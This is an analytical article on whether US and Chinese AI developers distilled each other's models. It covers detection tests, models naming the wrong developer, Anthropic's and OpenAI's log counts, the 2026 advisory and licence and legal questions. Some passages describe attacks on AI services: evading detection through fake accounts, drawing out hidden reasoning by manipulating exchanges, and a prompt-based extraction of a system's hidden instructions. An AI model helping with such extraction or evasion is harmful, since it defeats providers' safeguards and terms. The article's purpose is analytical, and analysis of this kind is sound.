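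Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, compare a suspect model with "shadow models" whose training data is known. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen model's worked solutions and 50 more on reference answers from another source, then measured which group the suspect resembled more closely over 500 questions. The test flagged every distilled suspect and none of the independent ones. With 50 shadow models trained on the reference answers, the lowest p-value it can give is 1/51, so it cannot establish a false-alarm rate much below 2%. Paraphrasing the Qwen solutions before training weakened the signal, but it was still detectable.

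The suspects and the shadows had the same base model and training procedure, which an examiner of a commercial model could not assume. The test also requires the teacher's owner to have logs of the questions the suspect's developer asked. Anthropic may have such logs for Claude, but Alibaba has none for downloaded copies of Qwen.

A related method tries to identify individual examples that a model was trained on. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), it scored 0.855 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while older methods scored below 0.5. The method would help an examiner who already has a suspected dataset, such as one of Nvidia's public collections.

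*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that handle images as well as text, and it reverses the usual direction. The examiner collects the suspect's outputs and checks whether the possible teacher assigns them a higher probability than other models' outputs to the same questions. This requires the teacher's token scores but only text from the suspect. Outsiders have that access when the teacher is Qwen and the suspect is Claude. However, two models can also write alike because they learned from similar data, so the reliability of the result would depend largely on the choice of comparison models.

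### Models that give another company's name

The most widely shared evidence of distillation, and also the weakest, is output that names a competitor when people ask a model who made it.

Chinese and American models have both identified themselves as models from the other country. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* (December 2024) reported that DeepSeek V3 identified itself as ChatGPT in the site's own tests. A LessWrong post, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. The same post reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of such confusion, reports that Google's Gemini-Pro once identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin.

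China News Service said that an Anthropic model had called itself Qwen. The model was probably Claude Opus 4.8. The article *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* concludes that the evidence shows only that the model gave the wrong name, and that nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company trained on Qwen's outputs.

Ordinary web text can cause a model to misidentify itself. The web contains many published conversations in which an assistant says it is ChatGPT. In Chinese text, the assistant is more likely to say it is Qwen or DeepSeek. Developers usually correct for this in post-training or with a system prompt, a hidden instruction that gives the model its name. APIYI, which sells access to models, attributes Claude's wrong answers in Chinese to a missing system prompt and to Chinese training text. It has a commercial interest in assuring customers that they are getting the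 real Claude, but its explanation fits the behavior. A model that gives different names when asked similar questions is probably guessing.

Wrong names are also too common to be strong evidence. In the LessWrong survey, 36 of 102 models gave another model's name at least once. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, including Baidu's ERNIE, which claimed to come from "OpenCore AI", a name no leading developer uses. Most of the wrong answers in *STEMMA* (2026) were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies people write about most. American models also confuse themselves with each other. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily misled about whether they were Claude.

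How strongly a wrong name suggests distillation depends on how much more often distilled models give one than other models do. Suppose that 40% of models distilled from Qwen sometimes call themselves Qwen, and that 20% of other models do too. A model calling itself Qwen would then only double the odds that it was distilled from Qwen, for example from one to nine to two to nine. Nobody has measured these rates properly. A developer can also easily delete the teacher's name from the training data, so a model that names itself correctly may still have been distilled.

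*Just Ask* reports that models from the American companies Arcee and Prime Intellect wrongly named DeepSeek when identifying themselves. Arcee had already published its distillation of DeepSeek-V3, so its model's answer is consistent with what is known but adds little evidence. Anyone who treats Claude calling itself "Qwen" as proof that Anthropic trained on Qwen's outputs would also have to accept Kimi calling itself "Claude" as proof that Moonshot trained on Claude's.

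### What would settle the claim for a closed American model

Outsiders cannot run most of these tests on the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Cisco's fingerprint needs the model's weights. VAIL's needs token scores, and Rawat and colleagues' method needs both token scores and an earlier version of the model. Anthropic can download Kimi K3 and measure the probability it assigns to Claude's text, but Moonshot can't download Claude to run the same test on Kimi's text.

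The Chinese claim would be fairly easy to investigate if the American company cooperated, because the alleged teachers are open models. An independent examiner could generate as much text as needed from Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, including their reasoning, and test whether the American model predicts that text better after post-training than before. The examiner should run the same test with text from other possible teachers, including the company's own earlier models, which it may well have used. The company would also have to provide models trained in a similar way without any outputs from Chinese models, so that the examiner could measure the false-alarm rate.

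The examiner would need to know how well a trace survives modern post-training. Most of these experiments tested small student models soon after they had imitated a single teacher, while commercial developers may use several teachers and then apply a great deal of reinforcement learning. Inkling would be a useful trial because its first fine-tuning data came partly from Kimi K2.5. If a test could not detect Kimi's traces in Inkling, a negative result for Claude would be weak evidence that Claude was not trained on a Chinese model's outputs.

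A positive result also wouldn't show how much Chinese-model output a company had used. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the right teacher ranked first after the student had trained on just 32 examples. A test that sensitive might detect text from Chinese models that a company had collected from the web without knowing its origin, whereas the ministry's September claim was about large-scale distillation. Records of which model produced each piece of synthetic data would show the amount directly, and an examiner with enough access to run the test could ask to see them. Chang and colleagues suggest that buyers could require such records in a "model bill of materials" and use fingerprints to check them.

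## The American evidence against Chinese developers

The American accusation rests mostly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs of who sent which requests to their closed models. The two companies have published counts and conclusions from those logs, but not the logs themselves. US officials have repeated the accusation, usually without saying how much of it they established independently.

### The White House accusations

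Kratsios's memorandum of 23 April gave outsiders little to examine. It was titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, according to a critical commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. Just Security reported that Kratsios claimed in it to have government information about the campaigns, but Defense One (2026) noted that he did not cite any specific company.

Kratsios also warned that foreign developers could sell products that seem to match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He added that distillation allows them to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Both claims describe possible effects of distillation and are not evidence that anyone has done it.

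The government may have got much of its information from the companies. On X, Kratsios wrote that the foreign entities used "tens of thousands of proxies", and Anthropic had reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts two months earlier. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the administration also planned to work with American AI companies to identify such campaigns. If Kratsios relied on Anthropic, the memorandum is evidence that the White House believed Anthropic's findings but does not independently confirm them.

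Kratsios's July accusation was far more specific. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, identified Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, as the one allegedly distilled. According to DW, Kratsios said Moonshot had used it to develop Kimi K3. He described an elaborate internal system that distilled American models on a large scale and switched between several means of access to avoid detection. He again cited information held by the government, and press accounts of his post mention no log, document or test that an outsider could check.

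Kratsios also said that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's powerful GB300 chips and had probably trained its models on them in Thailand. If Moonshot had that much computing power, it could have built a strong model without distillation, so K3's performance is weaker evidence that it copied Fable.

### Anthropic's counts

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it said the laboratories reached the model through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts.

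Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with "high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic observed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer that wanted to train on the best available model would do this. A reseller might have done the same for its customers, but Anthropic also found that the timing of the campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans.

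The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. They were Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu, which also goes by the name Z.ai. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collected the counts for five of them. The last column divides each count by the length of its period:

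| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1,640,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different lengths of time. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February count in under five hours. But Anthropic may have chosen the busiest weeks for the shorter periods, so scaling those totals up to a full year could overstate the annual figure.

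Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges also rose sharply over the summer. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges since April through about 25,000 fake accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Either the traffic grew very quickly after that letter, or Anthropic later linked more of it to Alibaba, in which case the count depends heavily on how Anthropic assigns accounts to companies.

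Anthropic says Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if Moonshot's own model, Kimi, had written them, and collected the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That is an average of under six requests per account per day, which would look like ordinary use to anyone checking accounts individually.

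If this is right, another possible explanation for a Kimi model introducing itself as Claude is that the answer came from Claude. This could only happen through Moonshot's service, since someone running the downloaded weights would get Kimi's own answer.

### From logs to training data

A provider's logs record what customers asked and what the model answered, but not what they did with the answers. Anthropic therefore has to infer that a laboratory used Claude's answers for training, mainly from the pattern of requests, such as variations of one narrow prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Many requests also asked Claude to write out its reasoning, which most customers have little reason to collect in bulk.

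Anthropic made a stronger claim about Alibaba, saying that it turned Claude's written reasoning into supervised fine-tuning data and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Logs of Claude's answers alone could not establish that. But Anthropic also said that Alibaba had used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure, so Alibaba's requests may have contained code or plans that showed how it was using the answers.

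An Alibaba engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug may be breaking Anthropic's rules, but this isn't distillation unless Alibaba also trains on the answer. If the 151 million exchanges include much ordinary programming help of this kind, the number overstates how much training data Alibaba collected.

Resellers make attribution harder still. In a February post, Anthropic described one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, it reported that some accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore can't assume that an account belongs to one laboratory, and has to sort the individual requests. The February post doesn't include an error rate for this sorting.

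The counts could also be too low. According to Anthropic, some laboratories bought saved conversations with Claude from resellers. Those conversations would appear in the logs as other people's use, even if Claude's answers ended up in a Chinese model's training data.

Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and wants tighter limits on chip exports to China. In a February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. It also has defensible reasons to keep its logs private, since they contain customers' information and could show these companies how it detects them. An independent auditor could address both concerns by examining a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

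### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI made a more cautious accusation in February. It told a House committee that it had evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including by new and disguised methods. OpenAI did not say in that sentence whether the attempts had succeeded or how extensive they were.

OpenAI published its second account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. It describes an effort, first seen in the first week of July, to obtain model reasoning that is hidden from users. The operators drew out the reasoning by manipulating their own exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations. OpenAI called this "consistent with adversarial distillation", which does not rule out other explanations.

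OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, wrote that OpenAI "did not offer hard evidence" for the link. Still, OpenAI was the second American company to name Moonshot based on its own records. OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings may not be fully independent, because Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories.

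The campaign was much smaller than those Anthropic described. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reported 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. The article's web address describes 16,000 as a two-day peak and refers to users, so the figure may not be a total. If 16,000 is the total, it is less than a thousandth of the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot.

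Even a small number of examples can matter when they contain full reasoning. In the detection experiments by Rawat and colleagues, some small models improved after training on about 1,000 examples. But OpenAI first saw the activity at most about two weeks before Moonshot launched K3, so the activity is unlikely to explain much of that model's ability.

### The September advisory

The three agencies that issued the advisory of 8 September gave more detail than the White House had. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, listed the models each company had targeted, and described how it had disguised its requests. The agencies dated the activity to "at least late 2024" and said the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

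Anthropic's September report also names five of the six companies, all except StepFun. StepFun's absence suggests that the agencies had at least one other source, perhaps another American provider. Anthropic also accused Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not name. The overlap supports the accusations only if the agencies reached their conclusions independently, and they may have started from Anthropic's data.

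MeriTalk reported that the agencies put the scale at billions of tokens across millions of interactions. That is surprisingly low, given that Microsoft used about 30 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to train one small model and Anthropic attributed well over 100 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. The agencies may have meant a minimum, or counted only activity that they could firmly tie to distillation.

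According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that Chinese developers' distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". Counting interactions cannot establish this. The agencies would need to know what else a company does, including how much text it collects elsewhere, how much computing it uses for reinforcement learning, and how well its models perform without the American data.

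The agencies also said the campaigns were conducted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). This is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed the campaigns, because Chinese officials could have learned of the practice from American newspapers, which had been reporting it for more than a year.

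The agencies also alleged that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers to save money. This would be consistent with distillation, but also with programmers using Claude or GPT at work. As with Alibaba's requests, the purchases may show unauthorized access without showing what the answers were for.

### What Chinese papers and patents disclose

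Reuters took a different approach and looked at what Chinese institutions publish. Its August review covered more than 80 academic papers and patent applications and involved the Jamestown Foundation, a defense policy institute in Washington. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) summarized three of the cases:

- A cyberwarfare unit of the Chinese military, Unit 96941, distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into a small model for processing sensitive military source code.
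- Researchers at the North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a system that classifies social media posts.
- The National University of Defense Technology distilled an American image-processing model so that it could run aboard drones.

Unlike the provider logs, this evidence is public. The researchers described their own work in papers, so anyone can read which model they used and what they trained on its outputs. Of the American evidence, these papers are the closest counterpart to Nvidia's dataset pages.

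But these cases differ greatly from what Moonshot is accused of. They involve universities and military units building small models for narrow tasks. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were also old by August 2026, and Haiku was the smallest model in its family at release. The third case may not involve a closed model, since many American image-processing models are free to download. These examples are not enough to support SiliconANGLE's conclusion that distillation let China match the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

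Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a wider review published in November, drew on more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It concluded that Chinese entities were finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the outputs of leading American models. The corporate disclosures and job advertisements are more relevant to commercial developers than the military papers are. Such documents can show that the practice is common in China, but they can't be used to reliably measure how much of a particular model came from training on American outputs.

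The August review helps explain the American concern. Just Security argues that the main reason for government action is to keep advanced capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Military use matters to that argument even when the student model is small, but it has little bearing on whether Kimi K3's performance comes from Claude.

### Moonshot's denial

Moonshot responded through the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in the week of Kratsios's accusation. It denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited original improvements to the underlying architecture.

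In its denial, as DW reported it, Moonshot addressed where K3's performance came from but did not say whether any of Claude's text had gone into K3's training. A developer can design a better network and also train it on another model's answers.

Outsiders can check part of Moonshot's explanation, because the company published K3's weights and a technical report. They can confirm that the architecture is new and test smaller versions of it to see how much it helps. If the architecture alone gave a large improvement on ordinary training data, the explanation would be more credible. But the weights don't come with a list of the training data, which would be needed to answer Kratsios.

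Other accused companies have said less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory. Two days after the advisory came out, The Next Web reported no known rebuttal from any company of the specific allegations against it. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has legal reasons to say nothing. But it leaves Anthropic's counts without a competing account from the people best able to dispute them.

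The Fudan commentary attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. Some officials may well have that motive, but they could still be right about how Chinese companies trained their models.

### Could Moonshot have distilled Fable 5 in time?

The commerce ministry argued in July that Chinese models had come out too soon after the leading American ones for distillation to explain them. Kimi K3 is a good test of this argument. Fable 5 was about a month old when Kratsios made his accusation on 22 July. Moonshot had launched K3 six days earlier, so it would have had Fable for perhaps three or four weeks before the launch.

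Three weeks is enough time to collect a great deal of text. Anthropic reported that Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges with Claude a day from May to July, a rate that would produce more than five million in three weeks. Nvidia used a similar number of DeepSeek solutions, about five million, to train its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models. MiniMax's quick switch in the earlier campaign suggests that a laboratory already collecting outputs can switch to a new model within a day.

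Training on the answers needn't take long either. A developer with a large cluster can fine-tune a model on a few million examples in days. Pre-training takes longer, normally weeks or months for a model of K3's size, but Moonshot must have done most of that before Fable came out.

The release dates do not rule out distillation from Fable, but they limit what it could have contributed. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in K3's post-training, but could not have built the whole model around them. Kratsios's statement that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3 could be true of that late stage while giving many readers the impression that the whole model was built around Fable's answers.

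Anthropic's findings don't fit well with his claim that the teacher was Fable. Anthropic said the campaigns it attributed to particular Chinese laboratories targeted its Opus-class models, and only one distillation case in its September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Much of Moonshot's traffic in that report also dates from May, before Fable was available. Claude Opus is therefore more likely than Fable to be the source of most of whatever K3 learned from Claude, and the ministry's timing argument doesn't apply to Opus because it is an older model.

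### How much distillation contributes

Both governments have made claims about distillation's importance that go beyond their evidence. American agencies call it the core of Chinese strategy, while China's commerce ministry objected to the idea that Chinese companies rely on it. No outside researcher appears to have published a figure for how much of the ability of K3, or of any other recent Chinese model, came from training on the outputs of American models.

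Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese laboratories' advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it added that its researchers had found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. This is useful evidence that the laboratories had enough data to make significant gains. It doesn't show that they used the data as well as Anthropic's researchers did, or what they would have achieved with other data.

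If each exchange produced about 8,000 tokens, as much text as an example in the OpenThoughts 3 dataset, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would contain around 190 billion tokens, many times more than Microsoft used. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would contain only about 1.2 billion. But an exchange may be one step in a long programming task. If each task took 50 steps, Moonshot's exchanges would cover 460,000 tasks, which is still a large dataset.

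Independent commentators, including Lambert, tend to describe distillation as a supplement to other training, though they are relying on informed judgement rather than measurement. Trevor Koverko, a co-founder of the technology company SapienX, told SiliconANGLE that it amounts to "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system".

Bessent overstated the limits of distillation when he told an audience in Dallas on the day of the advisory, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra outscored its own teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and a Chinese model could pass its American teacher in the same way.

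Better evidence may come from the effects of Anthropic's new safeguards. In October the company reported that, in early results, the safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese models depend on Claude as heavily as the agencies believe, the next ones should improve more slowly, especially in the programming and agent tasks that the campaigns targeted. The test would be imperfect, because the laboratories could use saved answers or turn to other American models. Still, continued rapid progress would count against the claim that distillation is the core of what they do.

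### The two accusations side by side

| | American accusation | Chinese accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands accused | Six companies in the advisory and seven in Anthropic's September report | "Many" US companies in July, and US companies generally in September, with no names |
| Main records | Logs held by Anthropic and OpenAI, and unpublished government information | Reports and datasets that US companies published |
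| Who can inspect them | The providers, the government and some partners | Anyone |
| What the records document | Requests and answers, from which the accusers infer training | The training itself |
| Stated scale | Over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot | "In large quantities", with no figure, although one Nvidia dataset has 25.7 million answers |
| Response of the accused | Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation | Nvidia, Microsoft, Thinking Machines and Arcee described the practice themselves |

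The American accusation is more specific than the Chinese one but harder to verify. Anyone can download the DeepSeek answers that Nvidia trained on. Outsiders can't check the claim that Moonshot made 23 million exchanges with Claude, so they have to rely on Anthropic or on the agencies, whose information may also come from Anthropic.

Some of this difference follows from what each side allegedly did. Nvidia had no reason to hide its use of freely downloadable models, so it left good public records. A company that used false accounts would be unlikely to describe them publicly, so it would be unfair to dismiss the American accusation for lacking the kind of disclosure that supports the Chinese one. The evidence that Chinese laboratories collected Claude's outputs on a large scale is fairly strong, since Anthropic has reported it repeatedly and in detail, and OpenAI has described related activity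 on its own service. The public evidence for Kratsios's claim about Fable and K3 is much weaker.

Anthropic could strengthen that evidence without releasing any customer conversations. It could run a test like Rawat and colleagues' on K3's public weights, using the full Claude reasoning that outsiders lack, and publish the results alongside results for other possible teacher models. It would still need a suitable earlier version of K3, which Moonshot might have to supply.

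## What licences, law and government measures allow

China's charge of a double standard depends on whether the American and Chinese practices use similar techniques and are similarly permitted. A developer's permission comes from the licence for a model it downloads or the terms of a service it pays for, and the same company may allow much more under one than the other.

### What Chinese developers allow

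Most of the Chinese open-weight models whose outputs American developers have trained on came with no limit on training other models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell software. The company told users that they could make derivative works "including, but not limited to, distillation for training other LLMs". Z.ai used the same licence for GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, and Alibaba chose a similar one, Apache 2.0, for the Qwen3 models that generated part of Nvidia's data. Neither licence has a rule about model outputs, because both were written long before language models.

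Some earlier Chinese licences were stricter. Alibaba's first Qwen licence, from 2023, forbade using Qwen's output to improve any other large language model. In 2024 Alibaba allowed this for some Qwen models if the new model's documentation displayed "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". An older DeepSeek licence, reproduced in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, counts a model trained on DeepSeek's synthetic data as a derivative of the DeepSeek model, so the licence's limits on use also apply to the new model. DeepSeek released the first version of V3 under those terms, which presumably covered the two models that Arcee distilled from it in January 2025.

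Some of these companies are much stricter with customers of their hosted services:

| How a developer gets the outputs | May it train another model on them? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, downloaded | Yes, expressly |
| DeepSeek's paid service | Yes, expressly |
| Qwen3 or GLM-4.6, downloaded | Yes, the licence sets no limit |
| Z.ai's paid service | Not a competing model |
| Kimi K3, downloaded | Yes, but some companies may need a contract with Moonshot |
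| Kimi's service in mainland China | Not a competing model, unless Moonshot agrees |
| Kimi Code, Moonshot's programming service | No |
| Kimi through Databricks, a US data company | Not a competing model |
| OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services | Not a competing model |

Unlike the other services, DeepSeek has platform terms that let customers use outputs for "training other models (such as model distillation)". Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to train models that "directly or indirectly compete with us". Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) contain a similar ban for users in mainland China, and users elsewhere have separate terms. In its *Kimi Code Community Guidelines*, Moonshot tells subscribers worldwide that distilling its outputs "goes beyond normal use". An American company that gets Kimi through Databricks also may not use the outputs to train or distill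 a competing model.

Moonshot therefore objects to the distillation of its hosted models in much the same terms as Anthropic. Its mainland terms also forbid customers to register accounts in bulk, lend them to others or automate their requests with scripts. Much of what Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing to Claude would break Moonshot's own rules. The commerce ministry describes distillation as the common way for models to learn from one another, but at least two of the companies it defends don't allow their own customers to do it freely. These restrictions don't affect the ministry's claim about American companies, because the developers that have disclosed using Chinese teacher models mostly used open weights.

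### The Kimi attribution clause

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added condition. According to Willison, a company must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in any commercial product that uses the model and has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

This clause became well known when Cursor launched Composer 2 without Kimi's name. Cursor was well over the threshold, having reported annualized revenue above $1 billion in November 2025, or more than $80 million a month. But the omission was not necessarily a breach, because a licensor can privately agree different terms with a customer, and Moonshot said it had authorized Cursor's use.

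It is less clear whether the clause applies to a model that only learned from Kimi's text. When the clause first appeared with Kimi K2, Duan (2025) asked in *A new kind of badgeware license*, a post to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, whether it would cover someone who used Kimi just to clean a dataset for training another model, and what counted as a derivative work. The same doubt applies to Inkling. Thinking Machines named Kimi K2.5 in its launch post, but if the clause applies to distilled models, a large enough product would have to show the name to its users.

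Moonshot went further with K3, as Willison noted. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires any company that sells access to language models, and that has earned more than $20 million with its affiliates over any 12 months, to have a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn far more than that. The licence exempts internal use, but defines it as use that does not make K3's outputs or its "underlying capabilities" available to third parties.

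If OpenAI ran K3 in its own data center, trained a GPT model on the answers and sold access to that model, its customers would never see K3's text but might get some of K3's capabilities. Anthropic describes distillation as the extraction of capabilities, and on that view OpenAI would need Moonshot's agreement. No court appears to have interpreted the clause, but it gives Moonshot a possible objection to American distillation that the K2.5 licence did not. The ministry's description of Chinese models as open to companies everywhere also fits K3 less well than earlier models.

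### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content*. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from training competing models, and Google has a similar rule for its Gemini API, the service through which developers use Gemini. These bans apply to American as well as Chinese customers.

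The three companies also don't offer these services directly to customers in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its exclusion to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, including China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese laboratory therefore isn't allowed to open an Anthropic account for any purpose.

### Three ways to train on another company's model

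Three hypothetical cases illustrate the legal position, and the training could be identical in all of them. In the first, an American company downloads Kimi K2.5 and trains a model on its answers. In the second, a Chinese company uses accounts opened under false names to collect Claude's answers and trains a model on them. In the third, an American startup uses an account in its own name to collect Claude's answers and trains a competing model on them.

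| Possible claim | US company with downloaded Kimi | Chinese company with false Claude accounts | US startup with its own Claude account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | No | Yes, though a reseller may be the party in breach | Yes, of the ban on competing models |
| Copyright in the answers | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Trade secrets | Remote | Arguable, especially for hidden reasoning | Weak |
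| Unauthorized computer access | No | Strong if Anthropic had already banned it | Weak |

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote in *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft* (2025) that it would put many AI companies in a better position than other approaches. Anthropic would have to show that the American startup accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. The loss may be hard to prove, so closing the account is often the only practical remedy. In a claim against the Chinese company, Anthropic might find that a reseller, rather than the company, had accepted the terms. It would also have to collect any damages in China, where courts have seldom enforced American judgments.

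Even a clear breach of a company's terms of use might not be enough to win in court. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in an article first posted in December 2024 that AI companies' terms are hard to enforce, and that bans on building competing models are among the weakest. One reason is that federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would give a company something like a copyright where Congress provided none. They found that developers had suspended accounts, but none had yet sought damages or an injunction.

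OpenAI's response to early American cases was mild. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points to Alpaca and Vicuna, models that Stanford and Berkeley researchers built in 2023 using text from OpenAI's models. Stanford cited OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build competing models as a reason to restrict Alpaca to non-commercial use. OpenAI is not known to have sued either university. But these were small research projects, so they reveal little about how OpenAI would treat a large American competitor.

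Copyright gives AI companies little protection for their models' answers because American law protects only works with human authors. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, when it rejected Stephen Thaler's attempt to register a picture that an AI system had made by itself. Claude's answers mostly have no human author, and Anthropic assigns any rights it has in them to the customer. A copyright claim by Moonshot over Kimi's answers would also fail for lack of a human author.

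If the answers were protected by copyright, competition between the teacher and student models would count against the student's developer. In February 2025 a Delaware federal judge rejected a fair-use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' editorial material to train a legal search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' own product. Unlike model answers, that material was written by human editors, and Ross appealed the ruling. According to the Fudan commentary, there was no clear precedent on distillation itself as of May 2026.

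Trade-secret law fits the Chinese case better because it depends on how someone obtained the information. The Defend Trade Secrets Act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, but it does not treat reverse engineering as one. The startup could argue that it only studied a product it had paid for, an argument that would be harder for a company that used false names.

Anthropic would also need to identify a secret, and an answer any customer can buy is not secret by itself. However, in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that taking a very large number of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to taking the secret database behind them. Anthropic could make a similar argument about millions of Claude's answers. Its case would be stronger for reasoning it hides from users.

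The medical AI company OpenEvidence made some of these arguments in February 2025, when it sued a competitor, Pathway. It alleged that someone at Pathway had used a false professional identity and carefully written prompts to extract the hidden instructions of OpenEvidence's system. The suit concerned instructions, not training data, so it is only a partial guide.

Trade-secret law can also apply to someone who acquires a secret with reason to know that another person obtained it improperly. In theory, Anthropic could use this rule against an American company that trained on Kimi after the White House accused Moonshot. Anthropic would have to show which of Kimi's abilities came from its secrets. Moonshot's K3 licence gives no warranty that the model or its outputs are free of other people's rights, so the American company would bear this risk itself.

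The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorized access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that it covers people who enter systems or files that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. A startup with a valid account has therefore probably not broken the Act. A company that returns under new names after a ban faces much more legal risk. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that Power Ventures broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP address. Liability in such a case depends on the unauthorized access, regardless of whether the company used the outputs for distillation.

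Existing law may still not deter a large foreign laboratory. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that neither Act is likely to be enough against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction. US officials have turned to sanctions partly for this reason.

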